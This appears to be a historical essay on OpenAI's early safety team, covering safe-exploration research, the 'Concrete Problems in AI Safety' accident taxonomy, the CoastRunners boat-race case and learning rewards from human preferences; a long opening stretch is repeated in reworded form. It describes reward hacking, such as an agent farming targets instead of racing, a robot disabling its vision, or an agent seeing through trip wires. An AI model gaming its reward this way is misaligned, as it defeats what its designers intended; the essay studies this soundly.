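# OpenAI's early safety team: safe reinforcement learning and alignment, 2016 to 2019

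## Reinforcement learning, safety and OpenAI in 2016

OpenAI's early safety team was a small group of researchers at the San Francisco artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory who worked between 2016 and 2019 on preventing AI systems from doing harm. Some of them taught systems what to aim for by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. Others trained systems to pursue a goal while keeping dangerous events below a set limit. Both approaches use reinforcement learning (RL), a method in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, and researchers called both safety research. But the approaches grew out of different literatures, with different ideas of what could go wrong, and the people working on them may not have had the same concerns.

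### How a robot arm learns

Suppose a robot arm has to learn to assemble widgets. Its *state* at any moment consists of the angles of its joints, the positions of the parts, and whatever else its sensors register. The arm then takes an *action*, such as closing the gripper or turning the wrist by two degrees. The rule that picks the action is the *policy*, which is now usually a neural network that takes the state as input. After each action, the state changes and the arm receives a *reward*, a single number. The designer might set the reward at 1 for a finished widget and 0 for everything else.

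Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a widget that the arm will finish ten steps from now adds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the return. States, actions, rewards and the rule that leads from one state to the next together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical setting for RL.

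*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) explains that RL suits problems in which judging a behaviour is easier than producing one. Nobody shows the arm how to build a widget, so it has to try things out, which is called *exploration*. A common method is for the system to take a random action every so often and the best action it has found so far the rest of the time. In a simulator, a bad action does no harm. On a real bench, the arm may snap a part, wreck its own wrist or hit the person standing next to it, even if the designer wrote down exactly the right reward.

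The reward can also be wrong. For example, if a camera counts finished widgets by their outline, the arm may learn to lay loose parts on the tray in the shape of a widget, and more training will only make it better at this. The arm breaks nothing and hits nobody, but it has learned the wrong task.

### Safe exploration before 2017

Engineers who wanted to use RL on expensive machinery were the first to face the risk of breaking it. *Safe exploration* means learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm along the way. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), at Siemens's research division, wrote *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* with industrial plants in mind. They call a step "fatal" if its reward falls below a fixed threshold. A state is "supercritical" if no policy can guarantee that a fatal step will never follow. It is "critical" if some policy can still guarantee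 this, but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. All other states are safe.

The two main parts of their method are a safety function and a backup policy. The safety function estimates, for each action, the lowest reward that would follow if the system took that action and then switched to the backup policy. The backup policy, which can be the plant's existing controller, steers the system back towards known states. Starting from a safe state, the system widens the explored region one level at a time.

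Hans and colleagues tried this on a toy gas turbine with two variables, fuel and "humming", a disturbance in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. More fuel earns more reward, but in their equations the humming grows at every step once fuel passes half of its maximum, and the controller can change the fuel by only 0.05 per step. A turbine can therefore be earning a good reward when failure is already unavoidable, because the controller cannot reduce the fuel quickly enough. In both of their experiments the system explored without taking a fatal step. Policies learned from the resulting data earned average rewards between 1.132 and 1.166, compared with 1.166 for the best possible policy. This is a good result on a very small problem, and they left systems with many variables, and real plants, for later work.

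At Berkeley, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) treated safety as a question of whether an agent can get back to where it was. Their paper, *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, opens with the example of a novice with a radio-controlled helicopter, who lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down and tries again a little higher. The guarantees for most exploration algorithms of the time assumed *ergodicity*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. This assumption fails for the helicopter because no policy leads from a crash back to flight.

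Later accounts often describe their rule as a demand that every mistake be reversible, and Ray, Achiam and Amodei summarize it that way. The actual rule is looser. Moldovan and Abbeel thought certain return too strict for most environments, since some unlucky chain of events can always break the system. They call a policy δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the machine, a return policy exists for which

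probability of getting back to the home state ≥ δ

with δ chosen by the user. The probability covers both chance and the system's own uncertainty about how its surroundings behave. Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. They therefore substituted a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. The algorithm first works out the best way home from every state, then maximizes exploration subject to the safety limit, and it repeats the calculation after each step as it learns more. The price is that it rejects some policies that are in fact safe.

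They also treated safety as a property of whole policies, and showed why a list of forbidden states is not enough. In one of their examples, a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state and differ only in their later actions.

By 2015, García and Fernández had sorted this work into two families. Methods in one family change what the system maximizes, and methods in the other change how it explores, for instance by giving it demonstrations or a teacher to consult. They use an example from an earlier paper to show why one might change what the system maximizes. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but yields only 44 + 2γ on a bad run, and another yields 310 + 2γ every time. Ordinary RL selects the first because its expected return is one point higher, while a worst-case criterion selects the second. The survey also describes a "constrained" criterion, which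 maximizes return while keeping some other measure above or below a bound, and it puts Moldovan and Abbeel's method in this category. Constrained RL, which OpenAI's researchers later advocated for safe exploration, has the same form, but it bounds a separately measured cost instead of the probability of being able to get back to an earlier state.

The field was still active in the summer of 2016. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) introduced an algorithm for a rover exploring an unknown map, which starts from places known to be safe and cautiously expands that set. The harms in this literature are mostly damage to the machine or its loss, such as a damaged turbine, a crashed helicopter, or a rover that cannot get back. García and Fernández even motivate the subject by the safety of the agent itself, giving expensive robots as their example.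 Researchers in the field usually take what the machine should do as given.

### Alignment and existential risk

Ray and colleagues, following a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and others, define *alignment* as the problem of ensuring that an agent behaves as its user intends. The widget arm that arranges loose parts for the camera is misaligned even if it moves gently.

The problem gets worse as learners become more capable. A weak learner may never discover that loose parts fool the camera, but a strong one will find this and any other gap between the reward as written and the reward as intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as the source of the extreme version, in which an agent far more capable than people has the wrong objective.

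That version is an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If people could neither correct nor stop such an agent, they might not get a second attempt. But alignment and existential risk are different subjects. A firm that wants its software to follow instructions has an alignment problem even if it never considers extinction, and someone who fears extinction might reasonably study safe exploration.

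A paper's topic is poor evidence of why its authors wrote it. Here, a person has *existential-risk motivation* if their words or actions show that they chose research at least partly because it may reduce existential risk from AI, even if that was not their main reason.

### OpenAI and its first safety researchers

OpenAI was in its first year in 2016. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded it as a nonprofit, and it was still small, with a staff of 45 in January 2017 (OpenAI, *Team update*). In July 2017, Dario Amodei discussed OpenAI with Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). By then it had about 55 people, and its main donors were Musk, Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, who gave through the foundation Good Ventures. Amodei thought OpenAI's research agenda was very similar to that of DeepMind, Google's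 AI laboratory, with its emphasis on RL and on learning across many environments.

OpenAI had a use for both literatures because it trained agents by trial and error and was starting to apply machine learning to robots. It also had at least one direct link to the Berkeley work. In *Team update*, a notice from earlier in 2016, Brockman introduced the engineer Jie Tang, who had worked on autonomous helicopters in Pieter Abbeel's laboratory. Nothing in the notice connects Tang with safety research, though.

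Amodei had a doctorate in physics. He had helped lead Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition project at the Chinese company Baidu, before moving to Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group.

- By June 2016: Paul Christiano, a Berkeley doctoral student who had already written a good deal about AI safety, was doing some of his research at OpenAI.
- July 2016: Amodei joined from Google Brain. OpenAI announced his arrival in August.
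- By January 2017: Christiano, until then an intern, became a full-time employee. The same notice welcomed Tom Brown, who would be a co-author of the team's 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, and Alex Ray, a former aerial-robotics engineer and later the first author of its 2019 work on safe exploration.
- July 2017: Amodei told Wiblin that the safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person due within weeks.

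Sources differ on when Christiano started at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), which reports his appointment to the board of OpenAI's foundation, lists him at the company from 2017 to 2021. Those dates fit his full-time job but leave out his internship. In the second half of 2016, the safety team seems to have consisted of only one full-time researcher and one student.

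### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Amodei's best-known safety work at that point predated his time at OpenAI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in June 2016 with six authors. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Christiano was at Berkeley. Only John Schulman listed OpenAI as his employer. According to the acknowledgements, Christiano did a minority of his work on the paper as a contractor for an outside research company and at OpenAI, and he had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The acknowledgements also thank Google Brain for encouraging publication. The agenda that OpenAI's safety researchers went on to follow was therefore largely developed at Google.

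"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about *accidents*, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. It sorts accidents by where the design went wrong and illustrates each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

The designer may have written down the wrong objective. If the objective covers only one aspect of a large environment, the result is *negative side effects*. For example, a robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. A designer can easily penalize breaking vases, but can't list every object the robot should avoid damaging. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot penalized for any change from the starting state would also resist changes that other people make. It is better to compare the robot's effects with what would happen if it did nothing, but this fails when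 doing nothing is harmful, as when the robot is carrying a heavy box and would drop it.

*Reward hacking* also comes from a wrong objective. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque. More ordinarily, a designer may reward a proxy for the goal. If the designer notices that a robot which cleans well uses a lot of bleach, and so rewards bleach use, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests about ten partial defences. For example, a second system could search for situations that score well but look bad to a human. Designers could also plant loopholes, called "trip wires", that raise an alarm when an agent uses one. The paper presents none of these defences as a full solution, and notes that a capable enough agent might recognise a trip wire.

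*Scalable oversight* is the problem of training an agent when the designer knows the right objective but consulting it often is impractical. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and put aside a stray phone, but it cannot stop to ask the staff about each object. The paper proposes showing the agent its true reward in only a small fraction of episodes, perhaps one in ten, and using a learned prediction of the reward in the rest. The team's work on learning goals from human preferences, which began in 2017, follows the same idea.

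In the remaining cases the objective is right but something goes wrong in the learning. The example for *safe exploration* is a robot that experiments with mopping techniques and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket. *Distributional shift* causes problems when a system is used in conditions unlike those it was trained in. Habits learned on a factory floor, for example, can be destructive in an office. Some of the authors had seen this problem in their own speech recognizers, which transcribed noisy speech badly but still assigned high confidence to their wrong transcriptions.

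Amodei and colleagues draw on existing research for safe exploration, which they call "arguably the most studied" of the five problems, and refer readers to a review by García and Fernández. They note that engineers often use a hard-coded rule, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when designers can list everything that might go wrong, but Amodei and colleagues doubt anyone can do that for an agent that runs a power grid. They mention more principled options, including methods with separate functions for safety and performance, and ask for a suite of test environments with varied hazards. OpenAI returned to both ideas in its 2019 work.

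"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" listed safe exploration (the wet mop) and reward hacking (the switched-off camera) together as "accidents", which made both look like engineering problems. In 2016, safe exploration already had theorems, algorithms and experiments on simulated turbines. The paper itself described research on reward hacking as predominantly theoretical, and much of that research came from people whom machine-learning researchers rarely read. I think the shared label was fair, since the paper's definition of an accident fits both problems. But the paper is weaker evidence of a single research programme than the shared list suggests, because it also separates the two problems by their cause.

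## Reinforcement learning, safety and OpenAI in 2016

OpenAI's early safety team was a small group of researchers at the San Francisco artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory who worked between 2016 and 2019 on preventing AI systems from doing harm. Some taught systems what to aim for by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. Others trained systems to pursue a goal while keeping dangerous events below a set limit. Both kinds of work used reinforcement learning (RL), a method in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, and both were called safety work. But they came from different literatures, with different ideas of what could go wrong, and the researchers may not have been worried about the same thing.

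### How a robot arm learns

A robot arm on a factory bench, for example, might have to learn to assemble widgets. Its *state* at any moment is the angles of its joints, the positions of the parts, and whatever else its sensors register. The arm takes an *action*, such as closing the gripper or turning the wrist by two degrees. The rule that picks the action is the *policy*, now usually a neural network that takes the state as input. After each action, the bench is in a new state and the arm receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The designer might set the reward at 1 for a finished widget and 0 for everything else.

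Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones counting for less. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a widget that the arm will finish ten steps from now adds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the return. States, actions, rewards and the rule that leads from one state to the next together make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical setting for RL.

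Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that RL suits problems in which judging a behaviour is easier than producing one. Nobody shows the arm how to build a widget, so it has to learn by trying different actions, which is called *exploration*. Commonly, the system takes a random action every so often and the best action it has found so far the rest of the time. A bad action does no harm in a simulator, but on a real bench the arm may snap a part, wreck its own wrist or hit someone nearby, even if the designer specified exactly the right reward.

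The reward can also be wrong. Suppose a camera counts finished widgets by their outline. The arm may then learn the wrong task, laying loose parts on the tray in the shape of a widget, and more training will only make it better at this. It can do so without breaking anything or hitting anyone.

### Safe exploration before 2017

Engineers who wanted to use RL on expensive machinery had to deal with the damage it could cause. *Safe exploration* is the problem of learning by trial and error without causing unacceptable harm in the process. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), working in Siemens's research division, addressed this problem for industrial plants in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. They call a step "fatal" if its reward falls below a fixed threshold. A state is "supercritical" if no policy can guarantee that a fatal step will never follow. A state is "critical" if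 it is not supercritical but at least one available action is fatal or may lead to a supercritical state. All other states are "safe".

The main parts of their method are a safety function and a backup policy. For each action, the safety function estimates the lowest reward that would follow if the system took that action and then handed control to the backup policy. The backup policy, which can be the plant's existing controller, steers the system back towards known states. Starting from a safe state, the system widens the explored region one level at a time.

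Hans and colleagues tried this on a toy gas turbine with two variables, fuel and "humming", a disturbance in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. More fuel earns more reward, but in their equations the humming grows at every step once fuel passes half of its maximum. Because the controller can change the fuel by only 0.05 at a time, a turbine can be earning a good reward when it is already too late to throttle back and avoid failure. Exploration stayed safe in both experiments. Policies learned from the resulting data earned average rewards between 1.132 and 1.166, the latter matching the best possible policy. This is a good result on a very small problem. They left systems with many variables, and real plants, for later.

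At Berkeley, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, approached safety in terms of whether an agent can return to the states it has left. Their opening example is a novice with a radio-controlled helicopter, who lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down and tries again a little higher. Most exploration algorithms of the time had guarantees that assumed *ergodicity*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. The assumption fails for the helicopter because no policy leads from a crash back to flight.

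Ray and colleagues later summarized this approach as a demand that every mistake be reversible. The actual rule is looser. Moldovan and Abbeel thought certain return too strict for most environments, since some unlucky chain of events can always break the system. They call a policy δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the machine, a return policy exists for which

probability of getting back to the home state ≥ δ

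and the user sets δ. The probability covers both chance and the system's own uncertainty about how its surroundings behave. Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. They therefore substituted a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. The algorithm first works out the best way home from every state, then maximizes exploration subject to the safety limit, and it repeats the calculation after each step as it learns more. The price is that it rejects some policies that are in fact safe.

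They also showed why a list of forbidden states is not enough. In their view, safety is a property of the whole policy. In one of their examples, a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state and differ only in what they do afterwards.

By 2015 there was enough of this work for García and Fernández to survey it and divide the methods into two families. One changes what the system maximizes, and the other changes how it explores, for instance by giving it demonstrations or a teacher to consult. An example borrowed from an earlier paper shows the reason for changing what the system maximizes. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ, but on a bad run it yields only 44 + 2γ. Another yields 310 + 2γ even at its worst. Ordinary RL selects the first policy for one extra point of expected return, while a worst-case criterion selects the second. The survey also describes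 a "constrained" criterion, which maximizes return while keeping some other measure above or below a bound, and includes Moldovan and Abbeel's work in this category. Constrained RL, which OpenAI's researchers later championed for safe exploration, takes the same approach but bounds a separately measured cost instead of the probability of being able to return to an earlier state.

The field was still active in the summer of 2016. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) introduced an algorithm for a rover on an unknown map, which starts from places known to be safe and cautiously expands the safe area. The harms in this literature are mostly the damage or loss of equipment, such as a damaged turbine, a crashed helicopter or a rover that cannot get back. García and Fernández motivate the subject by the safety of the *agent*, giving expensive robots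 as their example. Researchers in this field seldom question what the machine should be doing.

### Alignment and existential risk

*Alignment* starts from that question. Following a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and others, Ray and colleagues define it as the problem of ensuring that an agent behaves in accordance with its user's intentions. By this definition, the widget arm that arranges loose parts for the camera is misaligned even if it moves gently.

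The problem gets worse as learners become more capable. A strong learner will probably discover that loose parts fool the camera, which a weak one may never do, and will probably find other gaps between the written reward and the intended one. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the extreme case of an agent far more capable than people, with the wrong objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) cites the book for this case.

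That version is an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If people could neither correct nor stop such an agent, they might not get a chance to try again. But alignment and existential risk are different subjects. A firm that wants its software to follow instructions has an alignment problem even if it never considers extinction. Someone who does worry about extinction might reasonably study safe exploration.

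A paper's topic is poor evidence of why its authors wrote it. Here, *existential-risk motivation* means choosing research at least partly because it may reduce existential risk from AI. Evidence for it has to come from what the researcher said or did.

### OpenAI and its first safety researchers

OpenAI was in its first year in 2016. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded it as a nonprofit, and it was still small, with a staff of 45 according to its *Team update* of January 2017. In July 2017, Wiblin (2017) interviewed Dario Amodei about OpenAI for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. By then OpenAI had about 55 people, and its main donors were Musk, Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, who gave through the foundation Good Ventures. Amodei thought its research agenda was very similar to that of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory,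 with an emphasis on RL and on learning across many environments.

OpenAI had a use for both literatures because it trained agents by trial and error and was starting to apply machine learning to robots. It also had at least one direct link to the Berkeley work. Brockman's earlier staff notice, *Team update*, introduced the engineer Jie Tang, who had worked on autonomous helicopters in Pieter Abbeel's laboratory. The notice does not connect Tang with safety research.

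Amodei had a doctorate in physics. He had helped lead Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition project at the Chinese company Baidu, before moving to Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group.

- By June 2016: Paul Christiano, a Berkeley doctoral student who had already written a good deal about AI safety, was doing some of his research at OpenAI.
- July 2016: Amodei joined from Google Brain. OpenAI announced his arrival in August.
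- By January 2017: Christiano, until then an intern, became a full-time employee. The same notice welcomed Tom Brown, who would be a co-author of the team's 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, and Alex Ray, a former aerial-robotics engineer and later the first author of its 2019 work on safe exploration.
- July 2017: Amodei told Wiblin that the safety team consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person due within weeks.

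Sources differ on when Christiano started at OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), which reported his appointment to the board of OpenAI's foundation, dates his time at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. That fits his full-time job but leaves out his internship. In the second half of 2016, the safety team seems to have consisted of only one full-time researcher and one student.

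### Five kinds of accident

The safety agenda that Amodei brought to OpenAI was developed largely at Google. His best-known work on safety at that point, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, appeared in June 2016, before he joined OpenAI. Of its six authors, Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Christiano was at Berkeley, and only John Schulman listed OpenAI as his employer. According to the acknowledgements, Christiano did a minority of his work on the paper as a contractor for an outside research company and at OpenAI, and he had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The acknowledgements also include thanks to Google Brain for encouraging publication.

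"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about *accidents*, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. It sorts accidents by where in the design things went wrong, and illustrates each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

The designer may have written down the wrong objective. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment leads to *negative side effects*, as when a robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean. The designer can penalize breaking vases but can't list every object the robot should spare. A more general remedy is to penalize any change from the starting state, but Amodei and colleagues note that the robot would then also resist changes made by other people. Comparing the robot's effects with those of a robot that does nothing works better, but this comparison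 fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because doing nothing would mean dropping it.

*Reward hacking* also comes from a wrong objective. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision or cover the mess with something opaque. In a more ordinary case, a designer notices that a robot which cleans well uses a lot of bleach, rewards bleach use as a proxy for cleaning, and gets a robot that pours bleach down the drain. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests ten partial defences. One is a second system that searches for situations that score well but look bad to a human. Another is a "trip wire", a deliberate loophole that raises an alarm when an agent uses it. The paper says that none of these is a full solution and that a capable enough agent might see through a trip wire.

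*Scalable oversight* is the problem of training an agent when the designer knows the right objective but cannot check it often. A cleaning robot, for example, should throw away a sweet wrapper and put aside a stray phone, but it cannot ask the staff about each object. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes training in which the agent sees its true reward in only a small fraction of episodes, perhaps one in ten, and uses a learned prediction for the rest. The team's work on learning goals from human preferences, which began in 2017, follows the same idea.

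In the remaining cases, the objective is right but something goes wrong in the learning. The example for *safe exploration* is a robot that experiments with mopping techniques and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket. *Distributional shift* occurs when a system faces conditions that differ from those of its training, as when harsh cleaning materials that worked on a factory floor ruin an office. Some of the authors had seen this problem in their own speech recognizers, which could transcribe unfamiliar speech badly but with high confidence.

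Amodei and colleagues call safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of the five problems and refer readers to García and Fernández for a review. They observe that engineers often use a hard-coded rule, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when the designers can list everything that might go wrong, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. They mention more principled options, including methods with separate functions for safety and performance. They would also like a suite of test environments with varied hazards. Both ideas reappeared in OpenAI's 2019 work.

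"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists safe exploration (the wet mop) and reward hacking (the switched-off camera) together as accidents. In 2016, safe exploration already had theorems, algorithms and experiments on simulated turbines, while the paper describes work on reward hacking as predominantly theoretical. Calling both accidents made both look like engineering problems. Both fit the paper's definition of an accident, but the shared list is weak evidence of a single research programme, because the paper also separates the two problems by cause. That separation is not quite clean. The passage on side effects suggests that a designer often wants the task done "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". This makes constraints a remedy for a wrong objective, a year before OpenAI's researchers had an algorithm for them.

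"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses extreme scenarios briefly in its introduction. Public discussion of accidents, the authors write, has dwelt on cases such as superintelligent agents with misspecified objectives. In their opinion, "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and doing so can lead to imprecise speculation. They credit a "futurist community", including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with raising the long-term concerns. They describe their own focus as practical problems whose study should help against both short-term and long-term risks. They conclude that the risk of larger accidents is harder to gauge but still worth preparing for.

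These passages avoid framing the discussion around extreme scenarios, but they don't dismiss the possibility of them. Either an author who feared extinction and wanted sceptical colleagues to listen or one who was mostly thinking about unreliable speech recognizers could have written them. Amodei told Wiblin a year later that the aim had been to find problems with both short-term and long-term versions, which hints at his own thinking, but he was only one of six authors.

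*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still treats the list as a commonly cited taxonomy, and compares three of its problems with real-world cases to look for what such frameworks miss.

### The boat race

Six months after the paper, OpenAI described a real case of reward hacking in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which Amodei wrote with Jack Clark, the company's director of strategy and communications. An agent had learned to play CoastRunners, a video game that human players understand as a boat race. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but none directly for progress around the course. Clark, Amodei and their colleagues had included it in an internal benchmark because they assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

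The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing its movement to hit each one just as it reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track, but it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

The learning had worked, and the agent had found a very good policy for the reward it had. DeepMind (2020) uses the same example and explains that the points for targets, which were meant to help the agent along the track, changed which policy was best. A limit on collisions might have prevented the fires and crashes, but the boat could still have circled the lagoon without colliding instead of finishing the race.

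Clark and Amodei proposed that the agent instead learn its goal by imitating human players, from human ratings of its episodes, or by inferring from many similar games that the aim of a race is to finish. They warned that a reward function learned by a neural network could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal, and that an agent could exploit those too.

The team that grew from these beginnings may have been founded out of concern about existential risk, expressed in the practical language of 2016. Alternatively, researchers trained in safe exploration may have arrived with the concerns of their own field and come to share the worry about existential risk later. It is also possible that researchers in two programmes with different aims merely had the same employer.

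## Learning goals from human judgments, 2017 to 2019

In June 2017, six months after Clark and Amodei described the boat race and suggested learning goals from human ratings, OpenAI and DeepMind published a method along those lines. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training agents without giving them a score. A person watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior and picked the better clip in each pair, and the system estimated from these choices what the person wanted. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and their co-authors Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind.

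The method suits tasks, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot, in which people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily demonstrate it or describe it in code. People can't demonstrate the backflip because their bodies are unlike the robot's, and a hand-written reward has to combine rotation, height and speed in the right proportions. RL systems may need thousands of hours of practice, so Christiano and colleagues had people judge only a tiny fraction of it and trained a network to predict their judgments on the rest.

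### From choices to a reward

The system has two neural networks. One is the policy. The other is the *reward model*, which takes what the agent observed and did at one moment and outputs a number. Training consists of three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in a game or simulator, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
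2. The system picks pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person. The person chooses a clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair.
3. The system adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

To fit the choices, the system needs a rule that turns rewards into a prediction about a person. Let R1 be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip 1, and R2 the sum over clip 2. Then

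P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

If the totals are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as clip 1's total rises further above the other clip's. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one will beat the other.

The *loss* measures how badly the reward model predicted the choices. For each comparison it is

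loss = −[μ1 log P(clip 1 preferred) + μ2 log P(clip 2 preferred)]

where μ1 is 1 and μ2 is 0 if the person chose clip 1, the other way round if they chose clip 2, and both are one half for a tie. Suppose the reward model gives clip 1 a total of 2 and clip 2 a total of 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. If the person chooses clip 1, the loss is −log 0.73, which is 0.31. If they choose clip 2, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training reduces the sum of these losses, so a disagreement changes the reward model more than an agreement does, lowering the total for clip 1 and raising the total for clip 2.

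Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. Human choices therefore do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Because of this, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training the policy on them.

People also press the wrong key, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time. This keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95, so a single mistake can add no more than about 3 to the loss. Without this assumption, one mistaken choice between clips whose totals differ by 10 would add about 10 and could badly distort the reward model.

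They wanted people to spend their time judging informative pairs, so they trained three reward models on different random samples of the human choices. They then drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

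Most of the experiments used tasks with a known reward, including eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The researchers hid the reward from the agent and then used it to grade the agent. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also removed the rule that ended an episode when a robot fell over, because an agent could have learned from it that falling is bad. Contractors read a short description of each task and then spent three to five seconds on each pair of clips, with instructions to select the one "in which better things happen".

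On the robot tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the agents close to the performance of agents trained on the true reward. In other runs, the researchers replaced the person with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of the program's choices, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the reward model assigned reward to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human choices were between half as useful and just as useful as the program's, except on a robot called Ant, where they were more useful. This was apparently because the researchers had told contractors to prefer an upright robot, which turned out to be a helpful hint.

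Results on Atari were more mixed. With 3,300 artificial comparisons, agents matched or nearly matched ordinary RL on BeamRider and Pong, but they never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons usually did about as well as those trained on artificial ones, or slightly worse. They beat ordinary RL on Enduro, a driving game in which random exploration rarely gets the car past its rivals, because people rewarded any progress towards passing and the agent could learn from that. On Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got beyond the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

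Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) were blunter about the failures in DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, writing that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Qbert and Breakout. The paper reports Breakout scores of 20, and 50 with enough labels, but these came from artificial choices rather than human ones, which may explain the difference.

The backflip had no true reward to measure it against. A robot learned it from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice in the meantime, and a reward function that took two hours to write by hand produced a less elegant flip. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, a car learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other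 cars instead of passing them.

Christiano and colleagues supplied the choices for these new behaviours themselves, so the backflip is better evidence that the method works for people who understand it than that anyone could use it. The human results on the standard tasks also came from single runs, while the other curves averaged three or five. Still, the method saved a lot of human effort. People judged less than 1 percent of the agent's experience according to the preprint, and about 0.1 percent according to the abstract published at the NIPS conference. For an Atari game, the team estimated costs of $25 for computing and $36 for 5,000 comparisons at the US minimum wage.

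### Where the learned reward went wrong

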